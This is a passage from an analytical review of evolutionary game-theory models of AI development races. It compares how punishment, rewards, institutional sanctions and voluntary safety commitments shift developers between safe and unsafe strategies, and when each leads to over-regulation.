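A small change in the cost of punishing can decide who wins. With the effect fixed at 1, the punisher overtakes its target only if the cost is below about 0.5. At a cost of 0.55, the unsafe developer wins the prize after 198 rounds. Lowering the cost to 0.45 raises the punisher's speed by only 0.1, but the punisher then wins the whole prize after 181 rounds.

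### How efficient punishment becomes over-regulation

But an efficient punisher also wins its races when unsafe development would have left everyone better off. The table uses a setback risk of 0.1, deep inside the innovation zone, with the same cost of 0.3 and effect of 1. Each cell shows a developer's average payoff per round from the prize when it plays the strategy on the left against a rival playing the strategy at the top.

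| | Rival is PS | Rival is AU |
|---|---|---|
| **PS** | 50 | 70 |
| **AU** | 0 | 67.5 |

Punishers (PS), who develop safely, earn more than unsafe developers (AU) against either type of opponent, so punishing spreads. But a population of punishers averages a payoff of 50, about a quarter less than the 67.5 they would average if they all developed unsafely. This is another reversed prisoner's dilemma, like the one that detection can create in a long race, with punishing in the role of defection.

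A punisher gets 70 from beating an unsafe developer. Two unsafe developers average more than that only if the setback risk is below about 0.06. So in most of the innovation zone, a single punisher does better from the start than the unsafe developers around it. Han and colleagues find the same pattern in their simulations. Without voluntary commitments, punishment that is effective and burdens the punisher little makes safety common in a large part of the innovation zone, even though developers there would earn more by being unsafe.

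The next table gives the share of time that the whole population is unsafe, calculated from the same payoff formulas. The calculation includes round income and uses s = 1.5, β = 0.01 and no detection.

| Setback risk | Developers earn more if all play | No punishment | Cost 1, effect 1 | Cost 0.3, effect 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | UNSAFE | 100% | 100% | 12% |
| 0.6 | SAFE | 100% | 100% | 2% |
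| 0.7 | SAFE | 100% | 96% | 1% |
| 0.75 | SAFE | 96% | 49% | under 1% |

At a risk of 0.6, efficient punishment raises the average prize payoff from 30 to almost 50. At a risk of 0.1, it lowers the average from 67.5 to about 52. Inefficient punishment does no harm at low risk but doesn't help at 0.6.

Under the risk-dominance test, a sanction whose cost equals its effect cannot cause over-regulation. The term 2W/r is never negative, so the threshold cannot fall below 1 − 1/s, where the innovation zone ends. However, such a sanction also leaves most of the dilemma zone unsafe.

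Efficient punishment makes little difference in the compliance zone, where AS and PS share the population with or without it and unsafe development is already rare. Han and colleagues report that adding detection doesn't change the short-race results either.

"Over-regulation" here means only that developers earn less. At a risk of 0.1, a setback occurs in one in ten races that an unsafe developer wins against a safe rival. If that setback injures customers or bystanders, preventing it may be worth the lost income.

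### When an institution does the punishing

Peer punishment depends on enough competitors being willing to punish. Han and colleagues also consider punishment by an outside institution, such as the European Union or the United Nations, which slows every unsafe developer by s_β, whether or not its rival is safe. The institution isn't in the race, so punishing doesn't slow it down and there is no s_α. The model also omits the cost of the inspectors and courts that such a system would need.

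This removes the weak point in the peer-punishment cycle. Safe developers no longer have to punish anyone, so leaving enforcement to others does no harm. The model needs only the AS and AU strategies.

Han and colleagues test reductions of 0.5 and 1 and present the results as maps across different speeds and risks. The thresholds behind these maps follow from the basic race. If the sanction leaves the unsafe developer faster than a safe one, it still wins, but at a speed of s − s_β instead of s. Replacing s in the old condition gives

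p_r > 1 − 1/(3(s − s_β))

as the risk above which safety spreads. If the sanction makes the unsafe developer slower than a safe one, the safe developer wins every race between them and safety spreads at any setback risk, even zero. The table counts only the prize and treats the sanction as applying from the first round.

| Speed advantage, s | Developers earn more if all play UNSAFE, below | Safety spreads without a sanction, above | With s_β = 0.5 | With s_β = 1 |
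|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.20 | 0.73 | at any risk | at any risk |
| 1.75 | 0.43 | 0.81 | above 0.73 | at any risk |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.89 | above 0.87 | above 0.83 |

The stronger sanction reduces unsafe development more in both zones, which is useful in the dilemma zone but suppresses beneficial innovation in the innovation zone. Han and colleagues report the same trade-off, with the weaker sanction causing less over-regulation but also improving safety less. The table shows that the effect of sanctions depends on speed as well as risk. At s = 1.25, both sanctions eliminate unsafe development everywhere. At s = 3, safe development spreads in only about a tenth of the dilemma zone under the weaker sanction and about a quarter under the stronger one.

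In the usual example with s = 1.5, a reduction of 1 cuts the unsafe developer's speed to 0.5. Everyone ends up safe, and the average is 50 at any setback risk. The institution therefore raises the average from 30 when the risk is 0.6, but again lowers it from 67.5 when the risk is 0.1.

A regulator that looked only at the industry under the sanction could easily miss this loss. When two developers are both unsafe, the sanction holds both at half speed, and at a setback risk of 0.1 they would average about 23. Safe companies average 50, so the sanction would appear to be justified. Without the sanction the average would be 67.5, but nobody can observe that once the rule is in place.

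### Why a milder sanction doesn't solve the problem

A regulator cannot avoid over-regulation just by choosing a sanction of intermediate strength. The ideal sanction would make safety spread at exactly the risk where it starts to benefit developers, which is 0.33 at s = 1.5, but no fixed reduction in speed does this.

If a sanction reduces the unsafe developer's speed by less than 0.5, that developer stays in front and the threshold can't fall below about 0.67. Once the reduction exceeds 0.5, the safe developer is in front and the threshold drops straight to zero. Developers facing a risk between 0.33 and 0.67 therefore stay unsafe unless the regulator uses a sanction that also stops unsafe development below 0.33. At a reduction of exactly 0.5, the two developers move at the same speed, and the result depends on whether the sanction starts in the first round. If it starts in the second,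 the unsafe developer keeps a lead of half a step and takes the entire prize.

The sharp jump comes from the winner-takes-all prize. A developer that loses gets nothing, whether it finishes just behind its rival or far behind, so the sanction has little effect on the outcome until it is strong enough to decide the race. If the runner-up received part of the prize, incentives would change more gradually, leaving more room for a moderate sanction.

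There is also more room to slow unsafe developers when cutting corners makes them more than three times as fast. At s = 4, for example, reducing their speed by about 2.67, to 1.33, still leaves them faster than safe developers and lowers the threshold to 0.75, where the innovation zone ends. The general rule is to remove two thirds of the unsafe developer's speed. The regulator does not need to estimate the setback risk, because developers respond to it through their earnings, but does need to know how much speed they gain by skipping precautions.

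When the speed advantage is smaller, the regulator has to treat high-risk and low-risk races differently, so it again faces the problem of knowing the risk in advance. Han and colleagues therefore look for schemes that don't require this knowledge, such as penalizing only developers that have promised to be safe.

When people can establish early that the risk is high, Han and colleagues think strong sanctions may be the better tool. Their examples are new aircraft models, medical products and biotechnology. When the risk is still unclear, they prefer to reward safe developers, which doesn't cause over-regulation in their model.

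Poorly designed minimum safety requirements can also make AI products less safe, according to *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2026). The paper studies companies that build general-purpose models and companies that adapt them for particular uses. The company building the base model can invest less in safety and rely on the requirements placed on the company adapting it. The race model has no such supply chain, and its sanctions backfire by making competitors act more safely than is profitable for them.

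## When do rewards for safe developers work better than sanctions?

A safe developer can speed up other safe developers instead of slowing down unsafe ones. In *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives*, a rewarding safe developer (RS) always plays SAFE. Whenever its rival played SAFE in the previous round, RS raises the rival's speed by s_β and lowers its own by s_α. The reward represents support such as sharing knowledge or staff.

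In the dilemma zone, punishment usually reduces unsafe development more than rewards do. Rewards work better only when providing an incentive slows the giver a lot and changes the rival's speed by much more. The main advantage of rewards is that, unlike efficient punishment, they don't suppress risk-taking in the innovation zone.

### How much a reward has to give

When two rewarders meet, each receives a reward and pays for one, so both move at a speed of 1 + s_β − s_α. Against an unsafe rival, a rewarder loses the prize just as AS does. With the prize per round as the unit, RS is risk-dominant against AU when

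(1 + s_β − s_α)/2 + 0 > (1 − p_r)(s + s/2), or p_r > 1 − (1 + s_β − s_α)/(3s).

If a reward slows the rewarder as much as it speeds up the recipient, the two changes cancel out. At s = 1.5, the threshold then stays at 0.78, the same as for AS. If the reward slows the rewarder by 1.5 and speeds up the recipient by 3, the threshold falls to 0.44. Punishment can lower the threshold even when it slows the punisher as much as the target, because a punisher slows itself only in races it was already losing, while a rewarder slows itself in races where it would otherwise have shared the prize.

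Whether a reward can help the recipient more than it sets back the giver depends on what the giver provides. An engineer on loan to a competitor stops working for the lender, so the competitor gains roughly what the lender loses. Sharing knowledge is more promising, because the giver keeps it. But the example with a threshold of 0.44 assumes that rewards have a large effect. Two safe developers who reward each other move at 2.5, while an unsafe developer moves at 1.5, so taking precautions together is faster than skipping them. This removes much of the conflict between safety and speed that the model was built to study.

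### Why rewarders stay rare but still help

The table uses this cost and effect with a setback risk of 0.75. Each cell gives the average payoff per round that the strategy on the left earns from the prize alone against a rival playing the strategy at the top.

| | Rival is AS | Rival is AU | Rival is RS |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AS** | 50 | 0 | 400 |
| **AU** | 37.5 | 18.75 | 37.5 |
| **RS** | 0 | 0 | 125 |

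AS easily beats RS because it accepts RS's help without returning it. AS reaches a speed of 4 and takes the whole prize after 25 rounds, while RS moves backwards at a speed of −0.5. The two would tie without rewards, so giving even a tiny reward would make RS lose the prize.

So rewarders never last long. Han and colleagues find that the population moves from AU to RS, then to AS, and then back towards AU. The payoff formulas show how quickly each step happens. At β = 0.01, a single newcomer has the following chances of converting a whole population of 100:

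| Newcomer | Existing population | Chance of taking over |
|---|---|---|
| AS | AU | about 1 in 12,600 |
| RS | AU | about 1 in 135 |
| AS | RS | about 94% |
| AU | AS | about 1 in 520 |

Rewarders (RS) are much better than AS developers at converting an unsafe industry because they gain a lot from meeting each other. They earn more than unsafe developers once there are 19 of them, while AS developers need 61. AS then replaces the rewarders almost immediately, but the industry stays safe until an unsafe developer happens to take over again. As a result, the industry is unsafe about 20% of the time, compared with 96% without rewards, even though it consists of rewarders only about 0.2% of the time. Han and colleagues describe RS as a catalyst for safe behaviour.

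Rewarders could last if they helped only developers that helped them in return. AS would gain nothing from meeting them, and two rewarders would still average 125. With the same cost and effect, the population would almost never be unsafe at a setback risk of 0.75 or even 0.6. But the developers would have to agree on this before the race. A developer that helped first and checked afterwards would fall behind and lose the prize, for the same reason that copying a rival's last move fails in a short race.

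### Rewards and sanctions in each zone

Han and colleagues simulated rewards and punishments across a range of costs and effects. For two of these combinations, the table gives the share of time that the whole population is unsafe, calculated from their payoff formulas at s = 1.5 and β = 0.01 with no detection.

| Setback risk | No incentive | Punishment, cost 0.3, effect 1 | Reward, cost 0.3, effect 1 | Punishment, cost 1.5, effect 3 | Reward, cost 1.5, effect 3 |
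|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 12% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.6 | 100% | 2% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 100% | 1% | 97% | 86% | 84% |
| 0.75 | 96% | under 1% | 46% | 31% | 20% |

The lower three rows are in the dilemma zone. In this zone, punishment works far better when the incentive takes little from the developer applying it, because the punisher overtakes its target and wins the race. When the incentive takes a lot, rewards have a small advantage near the top of the zone, and a much larger one when developers copy success more closely. At β = 0.1 and a setback risk of 0.75, the formulas for an incentive that takes a lot give unsafe shares of about 96% with punishment and under 0.1% with rewards.

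Han and colleagues explain this exception partly by the strong flow from rewarders (RS) to unconditionally safe developers (AS) when cost and effect are both large. That flow can't make the industry safer, since both strategies are safe and RS resists unsafe newcomers better than AS does. A slower flow would leave the population unsafe slightly less often. Who bears the cost matters more. At a cost of 1.5, a punisher stops making progress and can no longer win the prize from an unsafe rival. A rewarder would lose to that rival anyway, and when it meets another rewarder, only the difference between effect and cost matters. A reward with a cost of 0.3 and an effect of 1.8 would therefore also leave the population unsafe 20% of the time, but punishment at that cost would work better.

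The threshold of 0.44 is again a poor predictor of how developers behave. At a risk of 0.6, RS comfortably passes the risk-dominance test, yet the population is unsafe more than 99% of the time. A lone rewarder has only about a 1 in 3,750 chance of taking over an unsafe population, while an unsafe developer has about a 1 in 9 chance of taking over a population of AS.

In the compliance zone, rewards make as little difference as punishment does, and AS has the population almost to itself.

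In the innovation zone, rewards leave unsafe development dominant, so they don't cause over-regulation. Even if rewarders took over, AS would soon replace them, and AU would then replace AS. Han and colleagues count this as the desired outcome because they drew the zones for a population containing only AS and AU. But with the expensive reward, an industry of only rewarders would earn an average of 125 at any setback risk, compared with 67.5 for unsafe developers at a risk of 0.1. Rewards therefore don't reduce developers' earnings here, but they also fail to establish the all-rewarder industry that would earn developers the most.

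### Making both available

Han and colleagues also simulate AS, AU, PS and RS in one population. Punishers accept rewards but give none, so they displace rewarders just as AS does. The results resemble those for punishment alone, and the researchers conclude that punishment is more likely than reward to prevail among competing developers.

Adding rewards doesn't prevent over-regulation. At a risk of 0.1, with a cost of 0.3 and an effect of 1, the population is still unsafe only 12% of the time, even though developers would earn more if it were always unsafe. Rewarders appear too rarely to change the result.

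Combining rewards and punishment can still be useful when incentives have a high cost. At a cost of 1.5, an effect of 3 and a risk of 0.75, the formulas give an unsafe share of about 9% with both incentives, compared with 20% for rewards alone and 31% for punishment alone. Rewarders help the industry move away from unsafe development, and punishers then make it harder for unsafe developers to return.

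### Is it better to reward when the risk is unknown?

Han and colleagues prefer rewards when the risk is unclear, and they say this fits the history of public rewards for innovation in Britain and proposals for Covid-19 vaccine policy. But their simulations cover only rewards that one competitor gives another, while a public reward comes from outside the race.

The advice makes sense for a regulator that mainly wants to avoid making developers worse off, but it is less convincing for one that wants the highest average payoff. For example, with a cost of 0.3 and an effect of 1, rewards are safe because they do nothing whether the setback risk is 0.1 or 0.6. Punishment lowers the average prize payoff by about 15 if the risk is 0.1 and raises it by about 20 if the risk is 0.6. If the two risks are equally likely, punishment gives the higher average. Rewards give the higher average only if the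 chance of the lower risk is more than about 56%, before counting any harm to outsiders.

Punishing when the risk is high is good advice only if an efficient sanction is available. If every available sanction also stops the punisher's own progress, rewards can work better near the top of the dilemma zone. A regulator therefore needs to know how much using an incentive slows a developer down, as well as how risky the technology is.

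*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models the same race on networks of developers. It recommends governance when the race is short, or before anyone has identified the type of race or its risk.

### Who pays for the reward?

A safe developer that rewards another falls behind its competitor, so peer rewards die out. An outside institution could instead raise the speed of every safe developer by s_β, for example by giving it computing power. The institution would provide all the rewards, so no safe developer would fall behind by giving them.

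At s = 1.5, a reward of 0.25 leaves unsafe developers ahead, but safety spreads once the setback risk exceeds 0.72, rather than 0.78 without the reward. A reward above 0.5 makes safe developers faster than unsafe ones, so they win every race between the two and safety spreads at any setback risk. Developers don't earn less as a result, even in the innovation zone. With a reward of 0.6, everyone is safe and earns 80 on average, whereas unsafe developers average 67.5 at a setback risk of 0.1 and 30 at a risk of 0.6.

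The institution must then decide whether the reward is worth the money. Counting only developers' earnings, it could justify spending up to 12.5 per developer per round at a risk of 0.1, and up to 50 at a risk of 0.6, so it still needs some idea of the risk. It also has to pay every developer once the policy succeeds, whereas an institution that uses sanctions has nobody left to sanction when everyone complies. Someone also has to verify which developers are being safe, which raises the separate problem of regulators' incentives. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024) examines that problem. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) lists as an open question which institutional arrangements best align companies' competitive goals with safety.

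Giving a careful company computing power is different from rewarding it for careful conduct. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Better performance raises a developer's chance of winning, and more safety lowers the chance of a disaster that hurts everyone. An outside party can make computing power cheaper for one developer or for all of them, but can't control how they use it.

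In this model, a very large subsidy to one developer can make a disaster as unlikely as the funder wants, because its competitors practically drop out and the recipient can spend on safety without worrying about them. A smaller subsidy can make things worse, because it may push a competitor to cut corners to keep up. Jensen and colleagues find that subsidising a developer that is only somewhat more safety-conscious, meaning that it believes safety is somewhat harder to achieve, often lowers overall safety. If the difference in beliefs is large enough, and only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidising the more cautious developer is better than subsidising its rival.

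These findings come from solving the model numerically at many test points, so they are not mathematical proofs. Jensen and colleagues leave the option closest to Han and colleagues' reward for later work. That option is a discount on computing power in return for a commitment to a certain level of safety.

Rewarding safe developers with extra speed can also add risk if speed itself is dangerous. The basic race leaves this out, because only UNSAFE rounds create a setback risk and a safe developer can go at any speed without danger. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, assumes that faster progress is dangerous because it brings riskier jumps in capability and leaves less time for safety research. In an illustrative scenario, three laboratories racing at full speed face a 75% probability of catastrophe. Requiring each to devote 25% of its computing power to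 safety research, instead of 5%, reduces this to about 54%. A common limit on capability research reduces it to about 4%, by stretching the critical period from 18 months to 69.

If Gan's assumption is right, faster safe development could undo part of the benefit of a reward. Sharing knowledge could still help by slowing development. When every laboratory in the model publishes its capability findings immediately, none can get ahead, and all slow to the pace they would have chosen together. Gan notes that real laboratories publish with a delay and keep some research private.

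Sharing the prize is another way to change incentives without speeding anyone up. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to artificial general intelligence in which players may deploy early even though they expect to be worse off for it. It proposes combining liability for unsafe deployment with windfall clauses, which require the winner to share its gains. In the model, sharing enough of the prize removes the incentive to rush.

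The same idea works well in the basic short race. Suppose the winner must give half of the prize to its rival, and a setback still destroys the prize for both. An unsafe developer and its safe rival then each get (1 − p_r)s/2, in units of the prize per round. Safety is risk-dominant when this amount is less than 1/2, or equivalently when p_r is above 1 − 1/s. Developers also start to earn more by being safe at this threshold, so the rule removes the dilemma zone without causing over-regulation, and the regulator doesn't need to know the risk. In the model, developers can't leave the race or put in less effort, so it can't show whether they would still invest as much under this rule.

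## How do voluntary commitments with penalties change the outcome?

A regulator that doesn't know the setback risk can also let developers decide whether the rules apply to them. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han and colleagues model a race in which two developers can agree beforehand to play SAFE. The agreement stands only if both accept it, and nobody may punish a developer that has refused. The preprint came out in April 2021 and a revised version in *Technology in Society* in 2022.

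Voluntary commitments can help even though the developers most inclined to cut corners can refuse them. In the model, the other developer sees the refusal before the race starts and skips precautions too. The refuser avoids any penalty but loses the advantage of racing against a slower, more careful rival.

### The five strategies

| Strategy | Accepts the agreement? | Action if the agreement stands | Action otherwise | Punishes breaches? |
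|---|---|---|---|---|
| AS-in | Yes | SAFE | UNSAFE | No |
| PS | Yes | SAFE | UNSAFE | Yes |
| AU-in (false committer) | Yes | UNSAFE | UNSAFE | No |
| AU-out (honest risk-taker) | No | – | UNSAFE | No |
| AS-out | No | – | SAFE | No |

The punisher, PS, plays SAFE only under an agreement and punishes only rivals that break one, whereas in the earlier sanctions model PS always played SAFE and slowed any unsafe rival. As in *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives*, punishment lowers the rival's speed by s_β and the punisher's own by s_α. AS-in keeps its agreements but does not punish rivals that break theirs.

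Committing can also lower a developer's payoff by ε per round, because the developer gives up other options. In the calculations below, ε is zero unless otherwise stated.

Han and colleagues leave out a strategy that commits falsely and punishes other false committers. A player using it would behave like AU-in towards everyone else and earn less against players using the same strategy.

### Racing against an honest risk-taker

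When PS meets AU-out, there is no agreement, so both play UNSAFE and finish together. At a setback risk of 0.6, with the usual prize of 10,000, race length of 100 and speed advantage of 1.5, each averages 30 per round from the prize. An unconditionally safe developer facing AU-out would get none of the prize, and AU-out would average 60.

| | Rival is PS | Rival is AU-out |
|---|---|---|
| **PS** | 50 | 30 |
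| **AU-out** | 30 | 30 |

A single PS developer among honest risk-takers earns the same as they do. Once there are two, they earn more than everyone else because they get 50 when they race each other. At β = 0.1, a lone PS developer has about a 1 in 10 chance of converting the whole population, while an unconditionally safe developer has practically no chance.

Han and colleagues demonstrate the effect with simulations and don't give a threshold for it, but one follows from the payoffs. With the prize per round as the unit, PS is risk-dominant against AU-out when

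1/2 + (1 − p_r)s/2 > (1 − p_r)s/2 + (1 − p_r)s/2, or p_r > 1 − 1/s.

This is the welfare threshold, the risk above which developers earn more if they are all safe. The two thresholds coincide because PS and AU-out earn the same when they race each other, so those payoffs cancel and the test only compares a race between two safe developers with a race between two unsafe ones. Therefore, without anyone having to estimate the risk first, committed developers replace honest risk-takers when developers as a group earn more by being safe, and the reverse happens when they earn less.

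A conditionally safe developer (CS) responds in the same way, but one round too late to save the prize. The agreement lets developers respond before the race starts.

The threshold also stays the same when more developers compete, as long as one refusal cancels the agreement for everyone. If all N developers commit, each gets 1/N, and if anyone refuses, each averages (1 − p_r)s/N. Everyone in a given race therefore earns the same, so the threshold depends only on how payoffs in all-safe and all-unsafe races compare. For five developers, the agreement lowers the threshold from 0.94 back to 0.33. Han and colleagues expect their qualitative findings to carry over to larger groups but leave group commitments to future work.

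### Racing against a false committer

AU-in accepts the agreement and plays UNSAFE anyway. Its partner has no warning and plays SAFE, so the race is the same as AS against AU in the basic model. AS-in is therefore risk-dominant against AU-in only above the basic threshold of 1 − 1/(3s), or 0.78 at s = 1.5. Playing UNSAFE against players who refuse the agreement doesn't protect AS-in here, so its protection depends entirely on the penalty.

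As in the earlier sanctions model, a punisher who is only slowed by punishing (s_α = 0.3, s_β = 1) can overtake the false committer and win the prize. If punishing stops the punisher completely (s_α = 1, s_β = 1), the false committer still wins, but later. At a risk of 0.6, the delayed false committer's average payoff is about 20, while two punishers racing each other get 50. Even punishment that stops the punisher can therefore keep false committers out of a population of punishers.

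Voluntary commitments with penalties work less well once AS-in developers are present, because the population can drift by chance from PS to AS-in, just as it drifted from punishers to AS without an agreement. At a risk of 0.6, false committers then take over almost at once. When punishing only slightly reduces the punisher's own payoff, a few punishers can also spread through the industry again, because they beat every false committer they meet. They can't do this when punishing greatly reduces their payoff, since a lone punisher among false committers then earns almost nothing.

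### What a pledge achieves without a penalty

A pledge without penalties makes no difference under the risk-dominance test. The journal version also concludes that voluntary commitments need peer or institutional enforcement to be effective.

At a risk of 0.6, the result is nearly the same in the full population, where developers can choose any strategy except PS. Without punishment and with β at 1, the value in the paper's main simulations, the payoff formulas imply that the industry is unsafe about 99% of the time. Honest risk-takers readily switch to AS-in. Developers playing AS-in then switch to false commitment, and the population stays there until it drifts back to AU-out.

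But near the top of the dilemma zone, a pledge can help a lot even without a penalty. Above a risk of 0.67, the race is a stag hunt. A lone unsafe developer earns less than the safe developers around it, so a developer does worse by breaking its pledge when the others keep theirs. The pledge also removes the obstacle to an unsafe industry becoming safe, because a careful developer no longer loses the prize to those that refuse to pledge. At a risk of 0.7, the formulas give an unsafe share of less than 1% at β = 1 and about 10% at β = 0.1, compared with practically 100% in both cases without the pledge.

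A pledge without a penalty holds only when there are few competitors. With five developers, the race becomes a stag hunt only at a risk of 0.87, so the pledge doesn't hold below that level.

Gan's model of laboratories choosing how fast to develop also predicts that a pledge without penalties would fail. If every laboratory promised to develop at the best common pace, each would gain by speeding up. In the illustrative calibration, a racing laboratory accepts another month of delay only if this lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 8.3 percentage points, but at the common pace another month lowers it by only 0.25 points. The model has no evolutionary process, so the instability doesn't come from developers copying whoever does well.

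### Simulations with peer punishment

Han and colleagues simulate all five strategies at β = 1 and find the same broad pattern with cheap and costly punishment:

- In the innovation zone, AU-out dominates, which is what developers as a group would prefer.
- In the lower part of the dilemma zone, PS dominates.
- In the upper part of the dilemma zone and in the compliance zone, AS-out dominates.

Han and colleagues compare voluntary commitments with a system in which PS may punish any unsafe rival. They describe that system as a commitment without a choice, since it treats every developer as if it had promised to be safe. Voluntary commitments avoid the over-regulation that this system causes when punishment has a low cost, and leave less of the dilemma zone unsafe when the cost is high. They report that this holds at weaker and stronger selection (β = 0.1 and 10) and across a range of costs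 and effects.

The next table gives the share of time the industry is unsafe, calculated from the payoff formulas at s = 1.5 and β = 1. Without an agreement or a penalty, the share would be 100% in every row.

| Setback risk | Cheap punishment of anyone | Cheap punishment of committers only | Costly punishment of anyone | Costly punishment of committers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
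| 0.6 | 1% | 1% | 100% | 67% |
| 0.7 | under 1% | under 1% | 100% | under 1% |

The first row is in the innovation zone, where developers earn more by being unsafe. Punishment that only slightly lowers the punisher's payoff still makes them safe if anyone can be punished. If only those who have committed can be punished, risk-takers who honestly decline to commit escape punishment. They earn as much as PS when they race PS, and more than PS when they race each other, so they replace PS.

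In the second row, where punishment is costly, false committers dominate the industry for long periods, though the agreement does get the industry out of the permanently unsafe state. Han and colleagues also find false committers when punishment is inefficient. They suggest that developers need a better way to punish cheats, such as damaging their public reputation.

A small commitment cost of 0.1 per round also helps, reducing the 67% in the table to about 20%. False committers (AU-in) pay this cost and honest risk-takers (AU-out) don't, so AU-out displaces AU-in more quickly. Developers that keep their promises can then displace AU-out. The cost is trivial for a safe developer earning 51 per round. A participation fee might therefore improve a safety agreement, if it is too small to deter honest developers.

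Han and colleagues report that AS-out succeeds at high risk but do not explain why, which is puzzling because the payoffs they describe favour the committed strategies. AS-in and PS play UNSAFE against AS-out because it has refused the agreement, so they win the prize. When each strategy races its own kind, all three earn the same. The risk-dominance test would therefore favour AS-in and PS over AS-out at any setback risk below 1. The choice between these strategies matters little for safety, because each produces a safe industry once everyone uses it.

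In a variant in the appendix, AS-in plays SAFE whether or not there is an agreement, while PS still answers a refusal with UNSAFE. Safety is similar in every zone, but PS and AS-in share the high-risk range instead of AS-out. (The caption prints AU-in for AS-in.)

### When an institution enforces the agreement

An outside institution can punish false committers instead. It slows them by s_β whenever an agreement is in place, and it does not punish AU-out. PS is no longer needed, so four strategies remain, and careful developers no longer gain by leaving enforcement to others.

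Han and colleagues simulate sanctions with reductions of 1 and 0.5. In both cases, the voluntary agreement makes the dilemma zone safer without suppressing risk-taking in the innovation zone. The weaker sanction, 0.5, leaves more of the dilemma zone unsafe.

The payoffs show where the boundaries lie. If the sanction makes a false committer slower than a safe developer, cheating loses the race and only honest risk-takers matter, so safety prevails above 1 − 1/s. If the false committer stays ahead, it wins at a speed of s − s_β. Cheating in a safe population then pays unless

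p_r > 1 − 1/(2(s − s_β)).

In the table, "rule for all" means that the institution punishes every unsafe developer, and "agreement" means that it punishes only developers who commit to safety and then act unsafely. Each cell gives the setback risk above which the industry is mostly safe, counting only the prize and assuming that developers copy success closely.

| Speed advantage, s | Developers earn more if all are safe, above | Rule for all, s_β = 0.5 | Agreement, s_β = 0.5 | Rule for all, s_β = 1 | Agreement, s_β = 1 |
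|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.20 | any risk | 0.20 | any risk | 0.20 |
| 1.75 | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.60 | any risk | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.75 |

An agreement can put the boundary in the right place at ordinary speeds if the penalty is strong enough that developers who break the agreement lose out. No fixed sanction on all unsafe developers could do this. Unlike with a general sanction, a regulator has no reason to limit the penalty, because a harsher one never pushes the boundary below the point where safety becomes worthwhile.

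The agreement also never does worse than the general rule in the dilemma zone. At s = 3 with the weaker sanction, the agreement starts to work at 0.80, while the general rule starts to work at 0.87. The difference is due to honest refusal, which lets the industry leave unsafe development without careful developers having to beat unsafe ones.

### What the mechanism takes for granted

The model assumes that developers or the institution always notice a breach, but partial detection may be enough. Suppose an institution catches only a fraction d of false committers, but early enough to deny them the prize. Against a safe rival, a false committer then gets (1 − d)(1 − p_r)s on average, compared with 1/2 for keeping its promise. At s = 1.5 and a risk of 0.6, cheating is no longer worthwhile once the institution catches one in six. At the lowest risk in the dilemma zone, it has to catch half.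 Detection after the race would be too late unless someone could take the prize back.

Someone also has to apply the penalty. Joining the scheme is voluntary, but the penalty is binding on those who join. Han and colleagues contrast this with soft law, meaning voluntary instruments such as codes of conduct and private standards that governments can't directly enforce. They expect the enforcing institution would have to be international, since developers may be in different countries. The model doesn't cover why developers would trust this institution, or how it would compel a developer that withdrew after gaining a lead.

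The assumption that matters most is also the least comfortable. Committed developers have to answer a refusal by cutting corners themselves. If they stayed safe, AU-out would beat them up to a risk of 0.78, as in the basic race. Suppose they respond with UNSAFE in only a fraction m of their races with refusers. PS is then risk-dominant against AU-out when

p_r > 1 − 1/(s(3 − 2m)).

At s = 1.5, responding half of the time gives a threshold of 0.67, three quarters of the way from 0.33 back to the basic race's 0.78. Developers that keep up their precautions out of conscience or because the law requires it would weaken the mechanism that makes agreements attractive.

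Some evidence suggests that people respond this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, the opponent's previous action was the strongest behavioural predictor of unsafe play. However, those participants were reacting to what an opponent had done, not to a refusal to make a promise.

The response also makes the transition dangerous. If half of the industry is PS and half is AU-out, only a quarter of races are between two committed developers. In the other three quarters, both developers act unsafely. If the PS developers were unconditionally safe instead, half of all developers would take precautions in every race they entered, although they would lose money by doing so. An agreement therefore reduces risk mainly once most developers have joined.

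### Commitments in ordinary dilemmas

Han and his co-authors studied prior commitments in general cooperation games before applying them to AI. In a simple model, a player proposes a deal, pays to arrange it, and demands compensation from a partner that breaks it. Han's overview of this research describes two kinds of player that could undermine such deals. Fake committers, who accept a deal and then break it, die out if the compensation is high enough. Commitment free-riders, who cooperate only if someone else arranges a deal, lose out because they defect when they meet each other. Proposing deals led to more cooperation than punishing defectors without a prior agreement, as long as the cost of arranging the deal was low enough relative to the benefit of cooperation.

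*Evolution of commitment in the spatial Public Goods Game through institutional incentives* (2024) studies players who contribute to a common pot if enough of their group has committed. When only commitment-breakers are punished, defectors can avoid punishment by not committing. This is a weakness in that game, where cooperation is always the better outcome. In an AI race, the better outcome depends on a risk that may be unknown, and the same loophole protects risk-taking in the innovation zone, where risk-taking is beneficial. The study is also relevant to how many developers an agreement should require. Intermediate requirements needed the least severe punishment to sustain cooperation, but the highest levels of cooperation needed both a high requirement and strong punishment.

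*Institutional Incentives for the Evolution of Committed Cooperation* (Han, 2021) models players who decide whether to join an agreement before playing a single prisoner's dilemma, and then whether to comply with it. An institution divides a fixed budget between incentives to join and incentives to comply. With a large enough budget, rewarding players who comply produces more cooperation than punishing those who don't. Under both schemes, using part of the budget to reward joining raises cooperation further.

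That last recommendation would be risky in the AI race. Suppose an institution pays each developer 10 per round whenever an agreement is in force. Two committed developers then get 60 instead of 50, and PS becomes risk-dominant against AU-out above a setback risk of 0.20 instead of 0.33. At a risk of 0.25, the payment would move the industry from unsafe development, worth about 56 per developer, to safe development, worth 50 before the subsidy. Developers' refusal to join is a reliable sign of a low-risk race only if joining has no separate reward.

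### How does this compare with the Windfall Clause?

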